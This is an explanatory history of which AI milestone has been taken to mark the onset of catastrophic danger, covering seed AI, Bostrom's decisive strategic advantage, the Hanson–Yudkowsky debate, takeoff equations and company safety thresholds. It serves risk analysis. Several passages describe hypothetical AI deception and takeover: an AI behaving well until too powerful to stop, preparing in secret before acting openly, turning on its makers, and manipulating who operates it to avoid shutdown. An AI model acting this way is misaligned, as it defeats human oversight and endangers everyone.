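# Which AI milestone marks the onset of catastrophic danger: how the answer has changed

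## What it means to say where catastrophic danger begins

Many people who think artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe have tried to name the milestone at which the danger begins. Some have pointed to a self-reinforcing process, others to one group's lead over its rivals, an upheaval in society, or an AI system gaining a particular ability. Each of them claims that catastrophe goes from a remote possibility to a real one at that milestone.

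The milestone people name most often has changed at least four times in about 25 years. Around 2000 it was seed AI, an initial program that could understand and rewrite itself. After 2014 it was a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. From 2016 many people named transformative AI instead, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In the early 2020s safety researchers turned to autonomous replication, in which an AI gains resources and runs copies of itself without human help. Since about 2024 the usual answer has been automated AI research, where AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, or greatly speed it up.

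If the danger has a starting point, it should not depend on when someone asks. The answers have changed anyway, partly because people learned things and changed their minds, and partly because they were often answering different questions. The history makes little sense until one separates those questions.

### Catastrophe and loss of control

Catastrophe here means harm to people on a global scale: deaths in the tens of millions or more, the breakdown of systems that whole societies depend on, or human extinction. A fraud or a cyberattack on a hospital can do terrible harm and still fall far short of this definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary document on how the developer of the Claude models manages such risks, has a similar definition, with "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as its examples. Anthropic says it uses the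 words in their plain sense, whereas laws such as California's SB 53 attach specific thresholds to them.

Loss of control is harder to define. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from governments, expert bodies and researchers and found no common one. Some writers think only a superintelligent system could escape human control, while others think a "sufficiently capable" one could. They also disagree about whether people could regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is permanent. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review that many governments support, describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 edition seems to allow slightly more scope for recovery. According to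 a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it says regaining control can be expensive or even impossible.

Stix and colleagues plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm), and proposed a scale with three categories. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, though doing so may take great resources. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as extinction. They do not present the boundaries between these categories as exact.

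Here, loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that people could regain it only with extreme effort or losses, if at all. A coding agent that deletes the wrong database does not qualify. Loss of control and catastrophe can each happen without the other. A group could cause a catastrophe by using an AI it fully controls to make a pandemic pathogen, and an AI could in principle escape its developers' control and do little damage.

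Reaching a milestone does not necessarily harm anyone. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, explained recursive self-improvement to readers of the news site Axios as a loop in which an AI improves AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. Scribner pointed out that crossing this threshold is not dangerous by itself. The fear is of crossing it without human control of the systems involved.

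### Three jobs: point of no return, early warning, policy trigger

Suppose a driver sets out on a long road with few filling stations. Past some point on the road, the car won't have enough fuel to reach either the next station or the previous one. Nothing marks that point, and the car runs just as well after it as before. The manufacturer has installed a warning light that comes on while there is still enough fuel for the driver to act. The driver's family may also have a rule to fill up whenever the gauge drops below half. Changing that rule to a quarter would not mean the car had begun to burn less fuel.

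The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can prevent or correct a catastrophe. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defined it as the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He argued that this might happen years before the milestones people usually watch for, such as a doubling of world output in four years. In one of his examples, a developer keeps a superhuman AI contained, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals and rival developers are about to release their own. In another, fairly weak AI systems have become so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI persuasion tools damage public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. In all three, it is already too late even though no AI has taken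 over. Kokotajlo allowed that people may lose this ability gradually over several years rather than on a single day.

His definition depends on who is trying to act and what they can do. The driver who can phone a friend for fuel has a later point of no return than the driver who can't. Similarly, two people can agree about everything an AI system can do and still place the point differently, because only one of them expects governments to step in.

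An early warning threshold is deliberately set below the danger point to leave time to respond. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says it may be sensible to supplement its threshold for automated research with others that are earlier or easier to measure and that require less demanding safeguards. Crossing a warning threshold should be harmless. If an AI system passes one and nothing bad happens, the threshold may have worked as intended, whereas the same outcome after a supposed point of no return means that the point was set in the wrong place or that the disaster is still to come.

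A policy trigger is a level at which an organisation has said it will add safeguards or stop. AI companies generally call their triggers capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, named in a safety policy, that require stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight.

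Companies make different promises. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical"; a model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them while it is still in development. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical level and the company cannot reduce the risk. Governments have begun to require thresholds too. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and signatories of the European code must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. However, there is no common trigger for recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, announced a project on the subject with an initial grant of $875,000. One reason it gave was that nobody has agreed on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action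 or a pause.

A trigger is a promise, so its level and consequences depend not only on the danger but also on what evaluators can measure, how burdensome safeguards are and what competitors are doing. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that was far enough below the next threshold, or one that had passed it if the stronger safeguards were in place. The 2026 version still ties thresholds to safeguards, but it separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry and will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That reason does not suggest that Anthropic had become less worried about what lies beyond the thresholds, although the changed consequences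 alone might give that impression.

The same confusion can arise over the longer history. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), by the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, was concerned with a point of no return. One assumption it recommended to designers was "Get it right the first time", meaning that they should make no unrecoverable error in the first AI to pass the human level. A company that adds safeguards when a model shows signs of being able to replicate is using a milestone to decide when to act, and it could do so while accepting Yudkowsky's whole argument. It is a mistake to treat the two milestones as rival estimates of the same thing. When people start using a milestone for a different purpose, it can look from outside as if their beliefs about the danger have changed.

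### Four kinds: process, position, effect, ability

The milestones also differ in what sort of thing they are, and this affects when anyone could know that one of them had arrived.

Seed AI is a kind of system, but the milestone is the process it starts. In *Re: seed AI*, a mailing-list post of November 1999, Yudkowsky stood by his claim to have invented the term and by a definition of it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The danger lay in what would follow, as each rewrite made the next one easier. Observers can confirm such a process only by watching it run, and in 2001 Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that it might reach superintelligence in weeks or hours.

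A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is a relative position. No test of an AI system on its own could establish that it has one, because the advantage depends on how the system compares with everyone else. The EA Forum's online reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction. An AI that wrecked civilisation and perished along with it would have caused a catastrophe without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage.

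Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, whereas terms such as superintelligence refer to what an AI can do, a contrast drawn in the Alignment Forum's entry *Transformative AI*. Holden Karnofsky, who was then directing grants at the Open Philanthropy Project, introduced his definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). One of his more detailed criteria concerns AI that could, unaided, develop a technology which "ultimately becomes widely credited" as the main driver of a society-wide transition. That test can be applied only in hindsight, so a company could not use it to decide whether to release a model next month. Karnofsky also stated that the post did not discuss risks, so the concept began as a way of saying how much was at stake and was only later used to mark where danger begins.

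Autonomous replication and automated research are abilities that evaluators try to measure. METR describes autonomous replication as models being able to copy themselves across servers, manage their own deployment and earn the money to keep running. Evaluators can break that into tasks and test a model on them before its release, so abilities suit early warnings and policy triggers better than the other kinds of milestone do. Automated research fits the category less neatly. One of Anthropic's two tests for it concerns an ability, whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is whether AI progress has sped up dramatically, which is closer to a process.

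### The five milestones in outline

| Milestone | Most prominent | Main proponents | Kind | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed AI | About 2000 to 2013 | Yudkowsky, building on I. J. Good (1965) | Process | Point of no return |
| Decisive strategic advantage | From 2014 | Bostrom | Relative position | Point of no return |
| Transformative AI | From 2016 | Karnofsky | Effect on society | Measure of the stakes; later a rough stand-in for the point of no return |
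| Autonomous replication | 2022 to 2025 | METR; some company policies, such as Magic's | Measured ability | Early warning threshold and policy trigger |
| Automated AI research | From 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Measured ability, partly a process | Policy trigger |

The dates show when each milestone was prominent. No milestone disappeared when the next one gained attention, and several people held more than one of these views at once. In METR's comparison of December 2025, half of the twelve company policies listed automated AI research or self-improvement among the threats they cover. Only the policy of Magic, a company that builds coding models, listed autonomous replication by name, and it also listed automated research.

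The arguments behind the milestones overlapped too. Tom Adamczewski's essay *A shift in arguments for AI risk* describes how some writers dropped *Superintelligence*'s assumption of a sudden jump in capability but kept its worry about AI systems with the wrong goals, while others turned to different worries, such as misuse or war between great powers. Adamczewski found that it was not always clear which argument motivated the people working on the problem, which is a reason to be cautious about assigning anyone to a single row of the table.

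The newest answer also has much in common with the oldest. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes AI systems that design better AI systems as an old idea that was abstract and futuristic until recently, and argues that there is still no clear framework for thinking about how it would turn out. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) is more sceptical, but it also connects the present debate about AI that writes AI code to a passage from 1965. In it, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

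## Seed AI and recursive self-improvement, 1965 to 2013

I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Most of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is about how brains store meaning and recall memories. The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph near the start, and the debate over seed AI grew out of that argument.

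### Good's argument, premise by premise

The paragraph contains four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

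Given the definition, the second and third steps are hard to dispute. The fourth also requires each generation to improve on the last by enough to find the next improvement, a premise Good left out. Suppose a machine 10% better than its designers can only design a successor 5% better than itself, that successor can only design one 2.5% better, and the gains keep halving. Intelligence then levels off about 21% above the original designers, and there is no intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument as a chain of machine generations. He called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. In a later reply to critics, he described it as the key issue.

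Good also had to explain why anyone would build the first such machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since having children is an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent, though he gave no calculation. He expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network and to learn by reinforcement, much as a child does.

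Good's 1965 paper opened by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and it mentioned the dangers only briefly. He allowed that the machine's value might be negative and that the human race might become redundant. In his best-known claim, the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences, because such a machine would be nobody's tool. That is a fair criticism of the 1965 paper, but Good addressed the dangers more fully elsewhere. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas by Luke Muehlhauser (2012), quotes him as allowing in 1959 that the explosion might end in the extermination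 of the human race. In 1970 he argued that people could not rely on switching off the power, since the machine might influence who its operators were.

A 1949 remark by John von Neumann, included in the same timeline, comes closer to naming a danger point. He thought machines that build other machines had a critical size, below which they could make only machines simpler than themselves and above which the process could become "explosive". Good's threshold was very high, because his explosion begins only after a machine outperforms everyone at everything.

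### What a seed AI would have to do

Yudkowsky thought a much weaker program, his seed AI, could start the process by working on its own design. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes four stages in such a program's understanding of its own code. At the first, it can make code run faster without changing the method, as an optimising compiler does. At the second, it understands what a piece of code is for, so it can replace one method with another that does the same job. At the third, it can connect a simple measure of usefulness, such as how quickly it retrieves a concept, to particular algorithms, and can invent and test new ones. At the fourth, it understands intelligence as the product of the whole system and can add a new process that contributes to it. Yudkowsky thought even the second stage was beyond the AI of 2002.

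He thought people would have to build a working general intelligence first, and that for a long time human programmers would make nearly all the improvements that mattered. He saw self-improvement as a consequence of seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

The feedback would come from what Yudkowsky called strong self-improvement. Human culture improves itself only weakly, because each discovery makes others easier but the brains that make the discoveries have hardly changed in fifty thousand years. In a seed AI, an improvement would also change the system that looks for improvements. Yudkowsky compared this to a row of dominoes. One improvement may lead to one or two more before the process stops, or it may lead to enough of them that the AI becomes able to find a new set. Past some point the AI would keep improving without human help, which he called open-ended self-improvement. That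 point was the milestone, and he admitted that nobody had any idea where it lay or how fast progress would be beyond it.

### Why it could begin below human level

An AI might surpass humans at programming long before it matched them at anything else. Compilers already outperformed human programmers on routine work, because they never get bored and can apply far more effort to each small piece of code. Yudkowsky likened human programmers to blind painters, since people must reason about code in the abstract, without the sense organ for it that an AI could have.

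Yudkowsky's other reason was evolution, which produced human intelligence without being intelligent itself. His 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* cited a rough estimate that natural selection had searched through 10^30 to 10^40 organisms before it arrived at humans, using mutation and recombination with no foresight. An AI could search far fewer designs than evolution and think less cleverly than a computer scientist, and still find improvements. Unlike evolution, it could also use each improvement immediately to look for the next. He thought Good's condition was sufficient but far stronger than necessary. His median guess for the threshold lay between an improved compiler, which would be too weak, and a very fast machine equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann working on computer science, which should be more than enough. He did not rule out that a specialised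 programming AI with less general intelligence than a mouse could be enough.

This makes the milestone very hard to observe. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving program either to "bottleneck" without outside help or to break through into rapid growth, with perhaps only a narrow border between the two. Just before the threshold, the program would look like one more research project making slow progress. A single new algorithm, or more computing power bought by a rich backer, might then push it past the threshold. From there it could improve by rewriting its own code and renting or stealing time on existing machines. It would not need new chip factories, which take years to build and are hard for outsiders to miss. Getting from the threshold to superintelligence might take years or seconds, and Yudkowsky was very uncertain what signs of competence the AI would show in the meantime.

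The case for danger depends on an AI having the wrong goals as well as on how fast it improves. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argues that an AI could destroy people without hating them, because it may have other uses for the resources that keep them alive. Such an AI might also behave well until it was too powerful to stop. The first AI with humanlike ability in AI research might become superintelligent before researchers and policymakers could develop adequate safety measures. If that is right, the start of this rapid self-improvement is a point of no return, because the last chance to fix the AI's goals comes before it.

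### The mathematics of runaway growth

Yudkowsky and colleagues saw two opposing pressures on the pace. Better AI is better at finding improvements, but the easiest improvements go first. A simple equation shows what depends on the balance between them:

dI/dt = c·I^a

Here I is the system's intelligence, treated as a single number, and dI/dt is its growth rate. The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent a measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth, so doubling I multiplies the growth rate by 2^a.

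Dividing both sides by I gives the relative growth rate, c·I^(a−1). If a is below 1, this rate falls as I rises, so the system keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. If a is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If a is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times add up to a finite total, so in the equation I becomes infinite on a definite date.

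If a = 1.5 and c = 1, with I = 1 at the start, dividing by I^1.5 and integrating gives 2 − 2/√I = t, which rearranges to I = 1/(1 − t/2)². The denominator reaches zero at t = 2. The first doubling takes 0.59 units of time, the second takes 0.41, and each one after that takes about 71% as long as the one before it, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units.

| Time | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
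|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

For most of the first unit of time, the three columns would be hard to tell apart with any realistic measurement of intelligence, and by the time the difference is obvious, the third system has very little time left.

Yudkowsky discussed a version in which a equals 2. In it, computers double in speed every 18 months while humans do the research. If the researchers ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5, and the whole series would finish in 36 months. He did not believe the figure, but he thought it pointed in the right direction because faster researchers ought to make faster progress.

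The equation stops describing anything real before it reaches an infinite value, because physical limits would intervene first. It also represents intelligence as a single number, which is probably wrong, and keeps the exponent fixed, though a system could have a = 1.5 for a while and 0.5 once the easy improvements were gone. It ignores the fact that some research has to wait for experiments or new hardware, however clever the researcher is. It also leaves out human programmers and competitors.

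For anyone looking for a danger point, the equation's most serious omission is a threshold. When a is above 1, any positive starting value, however small, leads to runaway growth. Getting a threshold requires an added assumption, such as a minimum ability below which the system finds no improvements by itself.

Yudkowsky illustrated such a threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. When k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's pile k reached 1.0006, the output doubled every two minutes, and he shut it down after 28 minutes. The output grew that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons were delayed. If all the neutrons had been released immediately, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. Fermi had calculated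 in advance which layer of uranium bricks would bring k to 1. Yudkowsky argued that nobody could do the same calculation for an AI, though he cautioned that he was not claiming an AI would behave like uranium.

He described a scenario for each range of k. Well below 1 there is a "fizzle", in which each improvement takes exponentially more effort and progress soon stalls. Slightly above 1 there is "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. Far above 1 there is the explosion, in which a single AI reinvests its gains within days or hours. He attributed roughly the combustion view to the economist Robin Hanson.

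### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where it would happen

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Hanson thought the world economy might come to double every few weeks or months, but he doubted that one small project could get far ahead of everyone else.

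Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to develop tools that improve each other, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what could persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about the technology unusually early, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and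 users. A project that kept its work secret would miss most of those insights.

Hanson also asked what lets one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. Gaps widen when success depends on a few crucial choices and when early winners can seize more resources, and they narrow when rivals can copy each other, share standards or need each other's products. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every alternative on Earth, whereas farming and industry spread far more evenly. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak much more easily, and he expected that to continue.

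Third, he argued for extrapolating from the few times growth had sped up sharply, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He preferred this to trusting a new theory of recursion that nobody had tested on anything familiar.

Yudkowsky replied to the Engelbart example that a mouse and a hypertext system may help an engineer, but they do not improve the engineer's brain, which would then have to design the next improvement. He saw the same limitation in every past case of compounding knowledge. He agreed that countries stay fairly close in their progress because knowledge crosses borders. But early humans left chimpanzees behind partly because no human genes leaked into the chimpanzee population, and AI projects with very different designs might be just as unable to use each other's improvements.

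He objected to the historical extrapolation because the trends came from a world in which human brains stayed the same. Minds running a million times faster than ours would experience the equivalent of the time from Socrates to Turing in about 21 hours, so it would be odd to expect them to still need 18 months to design the next computer chip. He also pointed out that people extrapolate from different histories. Hanson chose farming and industry, the futurist Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips, and one online commenter chose past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which had come true.

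Engelbart's failure is good evidence against a takeover by a team with better tools, but weak evidence about an AI that can rewrite itself, since his team had no such ability. That objection applies to every historical example, though, so Hanson was entitled to ask what evidence would ever count against Yudkowsky's theory. Hanson's argument about small insights is also harder to dismiss than the Engelbart example. If AI improves through many modest discoveries made in many places, a secretive project will struggle no matter how well its program can improve itself.

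Yudkowsky softened his position on this in 2013. Chess programs had improved faster once their developers began to share code, and this, together with Hanson's arguments, had moved him "significantly" towards taking the distributed outcome seriously. He still expected a local explosion, mostly because he thought the returns would be so large that even a lead of a few days would be decisive.

The disagreement affects what people should watch. If Yudkowsky was right, the danger begins inside one project with no earlier sign in economic statistics, whereas Hanson's view implies that it has no single starting place and that growth would speed up across the economy, giving people some chance to react. Hanson's scenario might still be dangerous, because, as Yudkowsky noted, AI systems might trade improvements with each other while humans, whose brains cannot install new algorithms, fell steadily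 further behind.

### What the 2013 report conceded

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to turn the argument into a research programme. He called the central unknown the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability a system gains when it uses the ability it has to improve itself.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. If each gain in intelligence had been exponentially harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken much longer than the step before it, and human brains should be much larger. But that step did not take ten times as long, and human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Other evidence suggested lower returns. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in its rating. The number of scientific papers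 grows exponentially, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concluded that no single law covers all these cases, and that nobody should pick a favourite curve and apply it to AI.

The evolutionary evidence is also less direct than he needed, because it concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains from outside. His question was whether a mind can keep finding ways to improve itself, and in 2013 there was no example to learn from.

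Yudkowsky was frank about how much followed from this. He said his model made only vague qualitative predictions. He listed some questions that research might be able to answer:

- How likely is it that an AI less intelligent than a human will start the explosion?
- How steep is the curve of self-improvement around human level?
- Will the early growth be smooth or jerky?

He doubted that there would ever be strong data on other questions, including how much time was left and which sign would best indicate that a project was about to take off. His median timing forecast differed from his colleague Carl Shulman's by 45 years. He was confident that an explosion would happen, but expected early attempts at a formal model to return "Dunno".

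He also thought one could only assign probabilities to the threshold. AI designs kept reaching new combinations of intelligence and computing power, and none had yet caused an intelligence explosion. He therefore put the chance that the next one would do so at much less than 50%, but thought it much more likely that one would within some number of decades. This is a reasonable way to handle ignorance, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether to run a particular program.

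### What Yudkowsky kept

Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier obsolete, including *Creating Friendly AI* and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. *Levels of Organization* had explained intelligence as five layers, which from lowest to highest were code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He no longer considered that theory useful for building an AI from scratch, but he still thought it was a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved.

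The argument about self-improvement had never depended on the five layers, so it survived without them. In 2013 he still held that an AI could begin improving itself below human level, that nobody knew at what level this would start, and that progress was unlikely to stop at human intelligence. But he had broadened his idea of self-improvement. By then it included an AI that wrote its own successor or earned money to buy more computing time, and even a population of AIs doing such things, so it would also cover much of what people now call automated AI research.

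In 2002 Yudkowsky had written that he was pursuing seed AI because he believed civilisation would benefit greatly from minds beyond the human limit, and might not survive without them. In 2013 he still hoped to create a "Friendly AI", one with reliably benevolent goals, that would undergo a local intelligence explosion. He recognised that this would put a careful project at a disadvantage. Its developers might want the AI to prove that each change to its code would preserve its goals, and the AI would need considerable skill in computer science before it could do that. A less cautious competitor could let its program start rewriting itself much sooner.

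## Decisive strategic advantage, from 2014

A careful project can go slowly if its rivals are far behind. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) made the size of that gap a central question. Bostrom accepted much of the story about seed AI, but he also asked how a successful one would change the balance of power. One project might get so far ahead that it could dictate the future, or several might succeed at about the same time and keep each other in check.

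He defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whoever has one could use it to form what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI.

The advantage might belong to a government or company that could take over the world with an obedient AI, or to an AI that could do it alone. Bostrom thought a project in control of the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage, but that the system itself would hold the power more immediately and might turn on its makers as well as on everyone else.

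### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

The likely size of the gap depends on the speed of takeoff. Bostrom measured takeoff from the moment a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult to the moment it vastly exceeds humanity's combined intellectual ability. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough to negotiate treaties and build new institutions. A moderate one lasts months or years, so people could respond with the institutions they already had. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on preparations made beforehand.

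If takeoff lasts a few days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. For a takeoff of moderate length, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible. He found that in six strategic technologies of the Cold War, the second superpower was between one month (putting a person into space) and 60 months (missiles with several independently targeted warheads) behind the first. Gaps like these are longer than a takeoff of a few days and shorter than one of decades.

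To estimate the speed, he used a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort can come from the project's staff, the outside world or the system itself. The "crossover" is the point at which the system supplies more effort than the other two sources combined. Doubling the system's capability adds little to the total effort well before the crossover, but nearly doubles it well after.

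In one of Bostrom's illustrations, outsiders supply constant effort and the system doubles in ability every 18 months, which implies that it gets easier to improve as it grows. At the crossover, the system contributes as much effort as all the outsiders combined. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the equation reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover. In the growth equation used earlier for seed AI, the exponent rises from 1 towards 2. If recalcitrance had stayed constant and the system had done all the work, growth would only have been exponential.

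So Bostrom needed reasons to expect recalcitrance to be low around human level, and he had several:

- Researchers might be missing a single insight, so that the AI jumps from well below human level to well above it when they find it.
- An AI that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, might master the Library of Congress in a few weeks.
- If the first human-level program ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much hardware.

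He also expected the effort put into improving the system to increase, first because a promising system would attract money and researchers, and later because the system would do the work itself. He concluded that a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one.

### The missing quantities

Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, did not think this argument worked. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014) she wrote it out as ten steps, including assumptions Bostrom had left unstated. She thought the most controversial step was that rapid improvement before the crossover would either already be explosive or soon lead to the crossover.

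In her example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, so they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. Google would get much more feedback if it also drove its employees' cars and organised their thoughts, and improved all of those services at once, but few organisations produce anywhere near most of what they use.

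Grace also looked for evidence that extra effort speeds up progress. Public funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but she found surprisingly little sign of this in measures of the technologies' progress. This is weak evidence because she looked at only one example, and not in depth, but the book contained no better estimate.

One comment under *Superintelligence 6* complained that the chapter gives no idea of how much optimisation power would grow or how far away the crossover is, though at least one of these has to be unusual for a single project to take over the world. Another asked why an AI that could read very fast would not have read most of the internet before it reached human level. Language models have since developed in roughly this way. They learn to read by training on huge quantities of text, so they used up much of Bostrom's reserve of unread material early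 on.

Bostrom did call his equation "merely qualitative" and his growth curves illustrations, but a qualitative argument can only show that an explosion is possible. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely favourable review, Brundage (2015) thought the book justified research on the problem without settling whether one project could outrun all the others. The review quotes several doubters, including Robin Hanson, who made much the same case as he had against Yudkowsky, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that growing complexity might halt AI's progress and may also limit human intelligence.

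Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used Bostrom's equation to argue against him. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the extra effort a more intelligent system can supply, so growth is roughly linear and there is no explosion. Benthall wrongly claimed that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom says a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rose moderately, as long as effort rose fast enough. Neither of them knew whether effort or recalcitrance would rise faster.

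Benthall's second argument was about prediction. A system that can only rewrite its own code can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. To improve further, it needs new data or new machines from outside. This is a good argument against an isolated AI reaching superintelligence by thinking alone, but it applies much less to an AI that can rent computers and run experiments.

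### Why the crossover is not the decisive advantage

The crossover depends on who is doing the work of improving one system, while a decisive strategic advantage depends on how much power its holder has compared with everyone else. Two AI systems could pass the crossover in the same week and then hold each other back, so that neither could dominate. Bostrom also thought the United States may have had a decisive military advantage from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons and no machine was improving itself. In his takeover scenario, the AI goes through an intelligence explosion, then prepares in secret before it acts openly.

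The crossover still affects who wins. Suppose takeoff lasts a year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to full superintelligence, and the second project is six months behind. The two takeoffs overlap, but the leader reaches full superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought that would be enough time for the leader to disable its rival and make its lead permanent.

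In a simpler example, two projects' capabilities grow at the same exponential rate, with one project always six months behind the other. If capability doubles every d months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(6/d), so the same six-month lead gives a larger advantage when growth is faster.

| Doubling time | Doublings in six months | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
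| 12 months | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 |

At the slowest rate, the follower might catch up by hiring better people or spending more on computers. At the fastest, the same calendar gap means the leader is working with a different class of technology.

### From capability to power

A 64-fold lead in capability does not give a project 64 times the power of its rivals. The lead might be in scientific output or in the number of AI copies the project can run, and neither converts into military strength at a fixed rate. A project that designs weapons 64 times as fast still needs factories and materials to build them. A rival's nuclear missiles still work even if its AI is worse. Rivals can also steal the technology or join forces against the leader.

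The leader may also start from a very small base. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to compete with the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that even a 10,000-fold gain would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

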